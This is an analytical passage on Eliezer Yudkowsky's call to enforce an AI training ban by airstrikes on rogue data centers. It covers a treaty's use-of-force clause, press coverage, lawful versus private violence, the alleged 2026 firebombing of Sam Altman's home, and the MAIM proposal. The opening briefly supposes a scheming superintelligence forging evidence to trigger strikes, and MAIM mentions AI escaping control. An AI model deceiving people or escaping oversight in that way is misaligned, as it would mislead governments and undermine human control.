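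Both replies assume a superintelligence. A weaker AI or a foreign intelligence service could also forge evidence, and governments can mislead themselves. Scher and colleagues list the 1998 bombing of Iraq among their precedents, but Iraq had no active nuclear program at the time. False evidence therefore remains a concern even if the replies rule out a scheming AI.

### A worked example

The dispute is easier to follow with numbers. The ones below are invented for illustration, and nobody in the debate proposed them. Take titotal's comparison between two treaties, one with a clause on bombing nuclear-armed countries and one without. Let *p* be the probability that AI kills everyone if the clause is missing, *r* the share of that risk the clause removes, *q* the amount by which it raises the chance of nuclear war, and *h* the toll of such a war as a fraction of the toll of extinction. The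 clause is worth having only if

*p* × *r* > *q* × *h*

If AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and the airstrike clause removes a quarter of that risk, the chance of extinction falls by 5 percentage points. In a world of 8 billion people, that saves 400 million lives on average. If the clause also makes nuclear war 5 percentage points more likely, and such a war would kill half of humanity, it causes 200 million deaths on average. Under these assumptions, the clause saves twice as many lives as it takes.

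Changing one number at a time gives quite different answers:

- If the risk from AI is 5%, the gain drops to 1.25 points and the clause does more harm than good.
- If the clause removes only a twentieth of the risk, the gain is 1 point and it fails again.
- If it makes nuclear war 20 points more likely, the cost rises to 10 points, twice the gain.
- If a nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity, the cost falls to half a point and the clause pays by ten to one. People who give great weight to future generations would set *h* lower still, because survivors could rebuild.

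The table assumes that a nuclear war would kill half of humanity and shows what share of the AI risk the clause would have to remove to break even.

| Risk from AI without the clause | Nuclear war 1 point likelier | 5 points likelier | 20 points likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 50% | Cannot break even |
| 10% | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% |

A high p(doom) makes the clause much easier to justify, because someone at 99% needs it to remove only about a tenth as much of the risk as someone at 10% does. But opinions about whether threats work can differ by more than a factor of ten. Someone at 10% who expects a holdout to comply without conflict could favor the clause, while someone at 99% who expects the holdout to defy the threat could oppose it. If titotal is right that an ultimatum would make the other country speed up its research, the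 clause adds risk (*r* is negative), and no p(doom) is high enough to justify it.

The value of *p*, the risk that remains once most of the world has agreed to stop, is also in dispute, and titotal considers it far lower than the risk today. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that the ban collapses without the clause, because a single holdout is enough to kill everyone. According to MIRI's governance team, members who learn of a rogue project and are not sure that anyone can stop it may abandon the agreement and join the race. If so, the clause also guards against members leaving, and *r* is larger than it first appears.

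The value of *r* also depends on whether the coalition can find the site before the training run ends and whether its bombs can reach the chips. After the run ends, copies of the finished model could survive a strike.

### Enforcement in the 2025 book and the draft agreement

Yudkowsky and Soares kept the demand in their book. According to Reason, they want an international coalition to destroy rogue data centers by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war, because "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons." Soares told The Spectator that if diplomacy fails, governments should be prepared to bomb data centers as a last resort, even those of a rogue state with nuclear weapons, "because otherwise you die".

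The If Anyone Builds It website makes the point more gently, saying that military force "may be required" against a country that presses ahead and adding, "This is not ideal!" It repeats the 2023 addendum's reasoning that governments should make the threat clear so that a miscalculation never forces them to carry it out.

Article XII of the model treaty puts this use of force into legal terms, under the name "Protective Actions". Scher and colleagues carried the article over almost word for word into their November 2025 agreement. A member may act when it has credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, is developing superintelligence or is about to. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the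 chips, or destroy them by military means. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, may not use the operation to annex land or topple a government, and must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop.

MIRI's 2026 summary presents this as a way to avoid war. It argues that a state that understands the danger may attack a rogue project with or without a treaty, so it is better for that state to have inspections, a dispute procedure and rules on proportionality. That is a reasonable case for writing limits down, but for several reasons the limits in Article XII are weaker than they look.

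No member needs permission to strike, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterward. In the November version, the United States and China must both agree, so either could apparently block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

The drafters base the right to strike on self-defense under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and building a data center is not an armed attack. Lawyers already disagree about whether a state may strike before an attack, and striking one over a data center would extend the concept of self-defense much further.

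Members also promise not to treat a measured strike as a provocation and not to retaliate. This could do a lot to keep the peace between them, but it doesn't bind a country that never joined, which was the case Yudkowsky raised in 2023. Neither version of Article XII mentions nuclear-armed targets.

Members could also reach the last resort very quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if members keep their AI chips, a country that broke the agreement might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to start again. The dispute procedure is correspondingly fast. An accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a call from the council. Scher and colleagues hope this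 is fast enough for other members to wait for a ruling before they act. Economic sanctions would have little time to work, since they usually take months or years to hurt.

### Whether to mention the bombing

Transformer's reviewer thought such drastic measures were understandable given what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but that the pair had described them "in the most shocking way possible." The reviewer advised them to point out that all international agreements rest implicitly on threats of military force, instead of just talking about bombing data centers. A commenter on titotal's post had made nearly the same complaint in 2023. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky was only describing how to enforce a treaty, and that it was "dumb" to be so explicit because it led to posts like titotal's.

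The premise that every treaty rests on force is too broad. As another commenter, dsj, replied to titotal's post, most treaties do not depend on war between states. Countries keep them because others would otherwise stop keeping them too, or would impose sanctions. Yudkowsky believes that all law ultimately rests on force, but even he called a strike on a non-signatory extraordinary. Readers who heard only that this treaty would rest on force, like any other, would not learn about its most unusual feature, the possibility of strikes on countries that had not signed it.

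Scher and colleagues considered leaving force out of their agreement. They note that similar agreements often omit it and that theirs might work without it. They included it because a threat deters better when the other side knows what will trigger it, and because this let them specify when members may use force and when they must stop.

Those are good reasons for a treaty, but they apply less well to a magazine essay or a bestseller, where the author chooses how to lead up to the subject. In the original TIME essay, Yudkowsky went straight from tracking GPU sales to a shooting war and airstrikes, and did not mention sanctions.

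## Was the essay a call for violence?

Many hostile readers ignored the essay's proposed treaty and focused on the airstrikes. Within days they called the essay an incitement to violence, and Yudkowsky replied that he had asked for a law. The two sides disagreed partly about what he had written and partly about what counts as violence. The dispute became more serious in April 2026, when a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

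### How the claim changed in retelling

Yudkowsky wanted allied nuclear powers to "run some risk of nuclear exchange", meaning that the country they bombed might respond with nuclear weapons. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* described this as a proposal to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching the technology. Further down, the reporter wrote that in Yudkowsky's view the great powers "should not stop short of a full nuclear exchange". The article thus changed the risk into a threat, and then into a war that the allies would fight on purpose. VICE also printed both of the disputed passages, so a careful reader could have noticed the difference. The headline is easier to defend than the article, because Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction above preventing a nuclear war.

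Other outlets kept closer to the text. Futurism described his solution as shutting AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase he had not used and which could cover a private bombing as well as a treaty. But it also quoted the airstrike sentence with its condition, that a country outside the agreement is building a cluster, and conceded at the end that his view "may be worth a listen". Data Center Dynamics used his own words, including "rogue", in its headline, *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*, although its readers build and run data centers.

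In the best-known attack, *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, a piece for his newsletter Pirate Wires, Mike Solana printed the two sentences verbatim and said he refused to pretend that Yudkowsky had never written them. He summarized the demand as airstrikes on any country that tries to build new GPU clusters, including nuclear powers, which is blunt but roughly accurate. He thought the violence Yudkowsky had just proposed was the only violence in the scenario that was not speculative, and Yudkowsky's later clarifications struck him as an attempt to obscure this.

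In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) complained that opponents had invented quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centers. He is plainly right about "nuking", but his case is weaker on "bombing", since an airstrike is a bombing and Soares used nearly that phrase himself when he spoke to The Spectator in 2025. The short version does omit the word "rogue", which indicates that the data center would be breaking a ban. Yudkowsky wrote that he had chosen the wording with care in the single day TIME gave him and had expected it to be clear even out of context, but much of his argument depended on that one easily omitted word.

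### Hypothetical questions on Twitter

Yudkowsky made the controversy worse with a reply on Twitter. A user had asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He replied that enough people should survive to form a viable population, with room to spare and a sustainable food supply, because humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars someday. Critics shared the reply as proof that he would accept billions of deaths.

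His answer follows from his premises as a comparison of two outcomes, because survivors could rebuild after anything short of extinction. But the question was about what people may *allow*, and he answered only which outcome is worse. He did not say who would do the killing, or whether anything besides the final number of survivors would count against it. Someone who saw only a screenshot of the reply could not tell whether he was making a grim comparison or proposing a plan.

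Yudkowsky joked at the time that he would lose all his magic powers if he ever failed to answer an absurd hypothetical honestly. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who defended the essay at length that spring, admired the openness but thought at least two of the answers were wrong and unwise to give. He compared Yudkowsky's position to that of a company whose users hunt for the worst thing its chatbot can produce. Mowshowitz wrote that some questions exist mainly to generate material for an attack, and he would have left many of them unanswered. That seems right, since honesty forbids false answers but doesn't require answering every question.

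### Lawful force and private violence

Yudkowsky's main reply to the charge was an addendum of March 30, 2023, which now follows the TIME essay in the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum. He began with two writers he admired. George Orwell had warned that governments win support for brutal policies by using euphemisms that hide the harm. Robert Heinlein, the science fiction author, thought it undignified for unarmed citizens to feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who defend their laws. Yudkowsky took from both that a person who proposes a law should admit what enforcing it involves. Enforcing a law means jailing people who break it, and guards may shoot those who try to escape. Enforcing a treaty may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. Yudkowsky wrote that he had stated what his proposal could require partly so that honest opponents could argue it was too much.

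Yudkowsky's defense rests on a distinction between force that the law authorizes and force that it does not. People usually mean the second kind when they say "violence". Someone who says "I do not endorse the use of violence" is not proposing to abolish taxes or to forbid people to punch a mugger. Yudkowsky did not claim that lawful force is always right or unlawful force always wrong. He allowed that one could make a case for John Brown, who raided a federal arsenal in 1859 to start a slave revolt. His own example was a city councilor who enforces rules against new housing. He thinks such rules are wrong, but also that shooting the councilor harms society and that a shooter who says the councilor was "being violent" is misusing the word.

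The addendum does not define lawful force, but Yudkowsky came closer to a definition in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He wrote that the force of a well-run state is predictable and avoidable, and that it comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn. You can pay your taxes, for example, and know that nobody will shoot you over them. This gives two tests, legal authority and predictability, and a use of force can meet one but fail the other.

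| Use of force | Legal authority | Can the target foresee and avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Police arrest a suspect | Domestic law | Usually |
| Treaty members bomb a member's banned data center | The treaty, if it provides for this | Yes, by keeping the treaty |
| Treaty members bomb a non-signatory's data center | None, unless the UN Security Council approves or self-defense applies | Yes, if they announce the rule first |
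| One person attacks an AI executive | None | No |

The arrest is the easy case, but even here a LessWrong reader objected in 2023 that a person shot by the police is just as dead if the shooting was legal. The reader mentioned Breonna Taylor, whom police officers killed in her home in Louisville in 2020. No rule she could have learned would have saved her. Yudkowsky's later wording allows for this objection, since he was describing how an ideal state works and said that not all countries live up to that ideal.

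A strike on a treaty member is harsher but similar in kind, because the government that built the site had agreed to the ban and could have complied with it.

The tests produce different results when the target country has not signed the treaty. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that authorizes force against a non-member, except when that country attacks a member first. The commenter also rejected Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor as a precedent, arguing that it was unlawful. The UN Security Council condemned the raid in 1981 as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The council could in principle authorize a strike on a data center, but the non-signatory in Yudkowsky's example is Russia, which could veto it.

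The same strike would be predictable. In Yudkowsky's 2026 example, North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. Diplomats would tell its government that North Korea was terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. North Korea would know what to expect and how to prevent it. Such force follows a rule but has no legal basis, so "lawful force" overstates the legality of what the essay's most controversial sentence proposes. "Act of war" would be more accurate, and people ordinarily call wars violent.

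Mowshowitz took a "call for violence" to mean a call for unlawful acts that no state has sanctioned, for launching a war, or for some other specific and imminent violent act. Since this definition includes war, the essay was not a call for violence only because the strike in it was conditional on a treaty that did not yet exist. Mowshowitz argued that being willing to bomb a data center is meant to stop anyone from building one, just as the police are willing to shoot bank robbers so that people do not rob banks.

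An individual's attack, the fourth case, fails both tests. Neither the essay nor the addendum supports it, whatever one thinks of the third case, and the example of the city councilor rules it out.

### What a sentence implies

Readers who understood all this could still think that Yudkowsky should have written the passage differently. On April 1, 2023, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, posted an explanation of why such statements go wrong, *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (Ngo, 2023). He borrowed two terms from another LessWrong writer, Chris Leong. Under *decoupling* norms, a speaker may ask listeners to judge whether a claim is true and set aside what it might imply. Under *contextualizing* norms, listeners expect the speaker to address the implications, and they treat silence about them as careless or evasive. People on LessWrong mostly decouple, but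 Ngo argued that public debates about policy mostly follow contextualizing norms.

People may hear "X is worse than Y" as "we should cause Y to avoid X." If a philosopher says that a child's accidental death is worse than an old person's murder, all else being equal, colleagues will hear a comparison of two outcomes, but other people may hear partial support for killing the old to save children from accidents. Ngo listed several reasons why someone could believe X is worse than a war and still reject starting the war to avoid X. A person might have a rule against starting wars, or fear that endorsing one would make others more likely. A leader might have the power to start a war only because people trusted that leader not to. And if many others doubt that X is so bad, going to war over it breaks a kind of truce between people who disagree.

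This explains the reaction to the nuclear passage quite well. Yudkowsky compared two outcomes, AI extinction and a nuclear exchange, and TIME's readers got the comparison without any of Ngo's qualifications. The same explanation works much less well for the airstrike sentence, because "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter" is an explicit recommendation.

Ngo thought people can say most such things in public if they take much more care, and that someone who decides the effort isn't worthwhile is not being dishonest. He also thought contextualizing norms exist partly for good reasons, since people can mislead with statements that are literally true or steer a debate by "just asking questions". He largely agreed with Yudkowsky on violence. He wrote that advocating violence by individuals is taboo, but advocating force between states is not when the intervention has wide support, and he urged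 people not to break that taboo or blur the line between the two.

One commenter thought "norm" was the wrong word. In this commenter's view, many readers cannot keep "if X, then Y" in mind while reading the rest of a complicated sentence, so they remember a simpler one that the author never wrote. Readers who already understood deterrence could make sense of the nuclear passage, but others would have needed a short lecture on international relations, which the commenter conceded would have improved the essay. Someone replied, less forgivingly, that "run some risk" is vague and that most smart people who spent five minutes looking for the sentences most likely to cause trouble would have picked those about a nuclear exchange.

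The reply is more convincing in this exchange. Yudkowsky could have added the ten words "even if that country threatens to retaliate with nuclear weapons." He wrote that explanation two days later, at much greater length, for a mostly different audience from TIME's.

Mowshowitz was more sympathetic to the essay but reached a similar verdict. He thought that anyone who shared Yudkowsky's beliefs about AI would see the proposal as the only sane one. He was less certain of doom than Yudkowsky but still favored international limits on training. If he had written the essay, he would have kept the demand for an international ban on very large training runs and left out the two widely quoted sentences, accepting that the result would be less stark. He did not go so far as to call Yudkowsky's choice a mistake, because the essay had come up at a White House briefing and he could not tell how much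 its boldness had contributed to that attention, or which bold sentences had mattered.

Yudkowsky argued in 2026 that if he had left out enforcement, the same critics would have laughed at him for not realizing that somebody would have to enforce "his pretty treaty". They might well have, but mentioning sanctions before the airstrikes would have answered them just as well.

### The prediction of private attacks

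Solana's article ends with the warning "You're going to get someone killed." He supported it with a comparison to abortion. He wrote that he had never believed people who called abortion murder, except those who planted pipe bombs at clinics, because anyone who really thought babies were being killed in a building down the street would surely do the same. Yudkowsky went on podcasts instead, so Solana did not expect him to take up arms. But Solana thought the world had plenty of unstable people looking for a reason to do something terrible, and that Yudkowsky was giving them one.

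The worry extended beyond opponents. On the Effective Altruism Forum, David Mathers responded to the essay by urging people to heed warnings against "naive utilitarianism", in which someone does something crazy because a quick calculation makes it look worthwhile. Another commenter agreed, and added that an enforceable treaty does not make it "open season" on other ideas that merely sound as extreme. On LessWrong, one person wrote that nonviolent movements succeed about twice as often as violent ones, but said violence "may be rational" for someone who believes that doom is likely and close. This remark, which described what follows from a premise, is a good example of the sort of sentence Ngo had in mind.

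Mowshowitz argued that, by Solana's reasoning, people who expect a catastrophe must be insincere if they commit no violence, and are to blame for anything done by people they persuade. They could escape both charges only by keeping quiet. Mowshowitz thought that everyone, whatever their view of the risk, should oppose attempts to silence the argument.

The first half of the trap is mistaken because believing that something is terrible does not commit anyone to a response that would fail to stop it. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with people in 1945 who expected the spread of nuclear weapons to end in nuclear war. They worked toward a system of agreements and did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove that they meant it, because such attacks would not have solved the problem.

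The second half is harder to dismiss, because an unstable person can respond violently to a warning that, properly understood, gives no reason for violence. In the March 30 addendum, Yudkowsky wrote that calling a treaty "violence" might itself encourage terrorism. If people hear often enough that the extinction warning implies bombing, some of them may believe it.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

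Prosecutors say that early on April 10, 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set an outer gate on fire and injured nobody. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026), prosecutors say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and told guards there that he wanted to kill everyone inside. They say he was carrying a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives. Courthouse News reports that prosecutors in a separate federal case allege he traveled to San Francisco intending to kill Altman.

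The evidence about his beliefs comes mainly from his writing. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) cites court documents in which he wrote about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that a Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the account is his, he had at least heard of the 2025 book. Neither fact shows that he had read the TIME essay, which was three years old by then.

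His lawyers give a different explanation. His public defender, Diamond Ward, cited "an acute mental health crisis" and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He pleaded not guilty on May 5 to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday (2026) reported. At a hearing on July 8, the defense said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment in place of prosecution, but his lawyers were not requesting it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. As of the July hearing, no jury had considered any of the allegations.

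The two accounts of his motive are compatible, because a person in a psychotic state can fixate on a real public controversy. If he was psychotic, the writing that prosecutors cite would show what he had fixated on.

Some people in the AI industry blamed the warnings for the attack. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, attributed it to incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. According to Yudkowsky, others went further and argued that any criticism of AI is "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that eventually provokes an attack by someone unpredictable.

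### How Yudkowsky answered

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky replied that Altman should have no fear of violence beyond the ordinary force of the law, "nor fire in the night". Yudkowsky said he wanted to save everyone, Altman included. He spent most of the essay arguing that private attacks cannot work. Other companies would buy the chips that a ruined company no longer needed, and other researchers would make the discovery that a dead one would have made. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind tomorrow, Google would replace him. Most campaigns get partial results for partial effort, as when canceling one coal plant slightly reduces warming. But stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

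He made the point most sharply with an analogy, saying nobody asks how sure parents must be that their child has terminal cancer before they start killing puppies, because killing puppies does not cure cancer.

A commenter who agreed with the conclusion thought the analogy wouldn't reach the people who most needed it. An attacker presumably believes that Altman, unlike a puppy, is part of the cause, and that removing him would buy time. Another commenter suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten other executives. Yudkowsky's claim that executives are replaceable is a fairly good reply to the first idea but a weaker one to the second. Against the second, he argues that movements that turn violent lose the sympathy of the public and politicians, and then fail. One commenter who had reviewed the research on protests put the chance that violent protest doesn't work at 80% and the chance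 that peaceful protest works at 90%, but was much less sure that violence backfires. Someone else objected that few researchers would want to publish the opposite finding.

An argument that violence is futile leaves open what a believer should do if violence ever did work. Yudkowsky presumably chose it because it doesn't depend on shared morality. He wrote that saying his side has morals would not convince everyone, but that even a reader who has thrown morality away should be persuaded by the claim that an attack saves nobody. One LessWrong commenter agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it, citing Parliament's war against Charles I. The commenter neither expected nor hoped that sane people would hold back from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. The comment appeared under an essay written to prevent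 the conclusion Solana had predicted, and it came uncomfortably close to that conclusion.

Yudkowsky accepted some responsibility, writing that leaders of the movement should ask their followers to behave and that they had been begging them to. He also thought it sensible for society to penalize a faction that seems to benefit from violence, because otherwise its leaders could send out assassins and then disown them. But no movement can prevent every act by a mentally ill person, and he refused to let "the whim of any madman" decide what people may discuss. He thought AI had become dangerous enough that silence would do more harm than it prevented. He also accused some accelerationists, people who want AI development to go faster, of taunting believers in the hope that one of them would turn violent, though he said these accelerationists were not typical of their side.

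Another commenter had heard that Stop AI and PauseAI both rejected the suspect's open interest in violence before the attack. This is hearsay, but if it is accurate, the groups had already rejected violence in private, as Yudkowsky says leaders have a duty to do in public.

### Influence and incitement

Lehane's complaint differs from the 2023 accusation. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), advocating lawbreaking is punishable as incitement in the United States only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The TIME essay falls far short of that standard, since Yudkowsky addressed it to governments and asked no reader to break any law.

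Speech can influence an attacker without recommending the attack. Showing that the extinction warning influenced the suspect would require establishing that he encountered it, believed it, and would not have acted without it. His alleged writings imply the first and support the second. Nobody outside the case can yet judge the third, and the defense's account of psychosis makes that harder.

Even if extinction warnings did influence the suspect, it would not follow that the advocates of a halt were responsible. Altman had also helped to spread the idea by signing the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. Telling people that their children are going to die is very different from calling extinction a risk, and an unstable reader might well respond to that difference. But nothing made public about the suspect shows which version of the warning reached him, or that a calmer one would have kept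 him from acting.

In his TIME essay of March 29, 2023, Yudkowsky told a mass audience that everyone would die if AI development continued, and that stopping it might be worth a war. He did not add that private violence would be wrong or useless. He said on Twitter the next day that it would be wrong, but he argued at length that it would be useless only after the attack on Altman's home. A sentence or two in TIME might not have stopped someone in the grip of a psychosis, but it would have made his position clear to every other reader.

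## Does one advocate's statement damage everyone's credibility?

Many people in the safety community accepted that Yudkowsky had asked for a treaty, and still wished he had left out the airstrikes. They worried that everyone else who worked on AI risk would pay for the remark. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. Officials, journalists and AI developers judge the safety community as one group.
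2. When one member says something extreme, these outsiders trust the whole group less.
3. The group needs their trust to win the policies that are within reach, such as safety testing.
4. The lost trust costs more than the extreme statement gains.

If all four hold, members should keep such statements to themselves. The argument rests on the idea that members share a reputation, which one person can damage for everyone. The argument doesn't depend on whether the statement is true, so even someone who agreed with Yudkowsky about rogue data centers could accept it.

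### What people feared in 2023

Soon after the essay appeared, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that they did not expect the demand for a shutdown to succeed, and that its failure would damage the community's credibility and make it harder to work with people who cared about alignment but also wanted to use AI to improve the world. Many AI developers fit that description. The commenter, who was less sure of doom than Yudkowsky and less cynical about the leading labs, thought a push to speed up alignment research might win more support than a long ban.

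Another reader asked, in effect, whose trust mattered. The community could stay friendly with the AI companies and work on alignment, or it could push governments to slow AI down even if that angered the companies. The essay helped with the second plan. If it alarmed the public and national-security officials enough to produce binding rules, developers would have to comply whether or not they still liked the people who had asked for the rules. But this reader also saw a danger of crying wolf, because if AI kept improving for a few years and nothing terrible happened, it would be harder to sound the next warning.

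When a forum member reported how four friends outside the field had reacted to the essay, another member, Wil Perkins, strongly objected to sharing it with people who knew little about AI risk, because it might turn them against effective altruism. Someone replied that TIME had a print readership of 1.6 million and that the essay never mentions effective altruism. Even the two friends who had found gaps in the argument took the concern about AI seriously. One found the essay overwrought but thought safeguards made sense, and the other favored slowing development drastically because experts considered the danger real. Four friends are a tiny sample, but most of the thread consisted of insiders guessing how outsiders would react.

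### Too many voices for one to define

In the most direct reply in the thread, a commenter argued that the community could no longer speak with one voice even if it wanted to. AI affects everyone, so all sorts of people would comment on its risks, including many who had never heard of the forum, and their credibility would vary widely. When there had been only a few major news articles on the subject, one bad impression might have damaged everyone's credibility. By the time of the thread, Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the AI critic Gary Marcus were all talking about the risks. The commenter thought outsiders could still lump them together as "the AI x-risk people", but were becoming less likely to.

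If people judged a group by averaging their trust in its members, one advocate's statement would do less damage to a larger group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official trusts each worried expert at 60 out of 100, then reads an op-ed and lowers one expert's score to 10. The average falls from 60 to 50 in a group of five, but only to 59 in a group of fifty. But people do not average like this, because they remember vivid statements much better than careful ones. A sentence about bombing data centers can outweigh dozens of sober reports, so the larger group protects its credibility only if outsiders can tell the experts apart.

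Two months after the essay, the developers whom the critics had feared alienating signed a version of the warning, the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. This was some early evidence that Yudkowsky had not made the subject too controversial for them to address publicly, though they might have signed sooner, or agreed to something stronger, if he had never written for TIME.

Another forum reader doubted that extreme demands hurt moderates at all. This reader thought the little evidence that existed suggested that radicals can bring a cause more attention and increase support for its moderate groups. If so, the second premise has the effect backward. But the reader cited other social movements, and a campaign that depends on persuading a few officials may not work like a mass movement.

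Holding back also had drawbacks, because officials cannot act on warnings from a community they have never heard of, even if they have no reason to distrust it. In the LessWrong thread on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a commenter wrote that researchers had argued about these dangers for years while the public and the world's leaders did not know the argument existed. The commenter blamed this partly on people and organizations that had deliberately chosen not to explain the situation to laypeople.

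### How a remark becomes a gaffe

In March 2025, a LessWrong discussion turned to why people who work on AI policy so rarely mention military force. One participant, who works on policy in Washington, found the silence baffling. American national-security officials have said openly that they might answer some cyberattacks with military strikes, but people in AI policy seemed to rule out such responses without ever discussing them.

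Another participant's explanation was that many people in AI policy work hard to avoid gaffes because they do not believe anyone rewards candor. They try to work out what is currently acceptable to say, test the limits very cautiously, and keep the approval of whoever decides their standing. If pressed, many would admit that force could be appropriate in some AI scenarios, but they think it too risky to say so.

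The Washington participant still didn't see why the statement was a gaffe. In Washington, it would be embarrassing to call AI a major threat to national security and then say the country could never use its military against it.

The answer was that people had seen opponents mock Yudkowsky and assumed, to be safe, that anyone who said something similar would be mocked too. The second participant had talked to people who called his mention of strikes one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy. As evidence, they kept pointing to Twitter threads and conversations in which opponents mocked it.

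This is one person's account of private conversations, and the people in them are anonymous, but the mechanism it describes is plausible. Opponents mock a remark, and colleagues who see the mockery expect more of it. They avoid the subject, which makes the next person to raise it look stranger. This can happen without any official being shocked. People who expect damage may stay silent even if none would come, and their silence keeps them from finding out.

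The evidence these colleagues offered was also weak, because opponents who mock an argument may have been hostile to it all along. Showing that the essay hurt AI policy would require examples of officials who had been willing to listen and then stopped because of it, or of a bill that lost votes because of it. Such officials might exist without anyone on LessWrong knowing, since officials who stop returning calls rarely explain why.

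Some of the damage, whatever its size, was avoidable. A MIRI staff member who helped edit the essay later said the editors had not foreseen how readers would take the airstrike sentence, and was comfortable calling the wording a mistake. The staff member would have clarified the meaning but kept the policy. Mowshowitz would have cut the sentence.

### The same idea from other authors

A paper by three people Washington was more used to hearing from had prompted the discussion. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that states would sabotage one another's most ambitious AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the May 2023 extinction statement. Eric Schmidt had run Google and chaired a national commission on AI and security. Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

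They named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country is about to build an AI that would let it dominate all others, or that might escape control, its rivals will try to stop the project because waiting is too dangerous. If every government knows this, none has much reason to race to build such an AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues described a ladder of escalating attacks. A rival would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, for example through hackers or blackmailed insiders. If that failed, it might launch open cyberattacks, including on nearby power plants. After that, "some leaders may contemplate kinetic attacks on datacenters", meaning physical attacks such as bombing, though the authors thought these were probably unnecessary. Above that were wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated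 to AI.

This overlaps a good deal with Yudkowsky's proposal. In both, a state would destroy a foreign data center before a dangerous AI is finished there, because the finished AI would be worse than the risk of war. The three authors also hold that treaties on AI fail without a threat of force. They want rival powers to make the steps of escalation clear to each other beforehand, and Yudkowsky's addendum gave a similar reason for announcing the policy in advance.

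MAIM is in one way more alarming than Yudkowsky's proposal, in which a coalition would enforce an international agreement. Under MAIM, any capable state could attack on its own judgment, and American data centers would be targets as much as Chinese ones.

| | Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an attack | A GPU cluster that breaks the moratorium | A rival's bid for AI dominance |
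| Who attacks | Countries that support the moratorium | Any threatened state |
| Where bombing comes in | Straight after the tracking of GPU sales | After espionage, sabotage and cyberattacks |
| How the authors put it | "be willing to destroy" | "may contemplate" |
| What happens to AI development | Large training runs stop | Countries keep competing, within limits |
| Main fear | Everyone dies | One state dominates the world or destroys it |

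The press treated the paper as a warning against recklessness. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, opened with the danger that a crash program to build superintelligence would backfire on the United States. Gizmodo's headline, *Eric Schmidt Suggests Countries Could Engage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)*, attributed the idea of sabotage to Schmidt, and the article explained that an American project would invite retaliation. Transformer's *Can we deter a race to superintelligence?* called the paper "splashy" and MAIM its most notable new idea. On a podcast from Lawfare, which covers national-security law and policy, the host called MAIM a "provocative new concept" and began by asking Hendrycks why he and his coauthors had published the paper then. Critics had mocked Yudkowsky and accused him of incitement for much the same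 idea.

The three authors also summarized their argument in an op-ed for TIME, as Mowshowitz mentions in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, so the choice of magazine does not explain the difference.

It would be tempting to conclude that Yudkowsky's phrasing was the whole problem, but too much else differed between the two publications:

- A former chief executive of Google gets a hearing that a self-taught writer with no government experience does not.
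- By 2025, officials had spent two more years hearing about AI, and far more people took its risks seriously.
- Yudkowsky wanted the companies to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues called a moratorium "aspirational, but not a viable plan", so they threatened much less of the industry's business.
- Yudkowsky recommended a strike under stated conditions, while they mostly predicted what governments would do. In a list of questions and answers they denied that they were advocating attacks.

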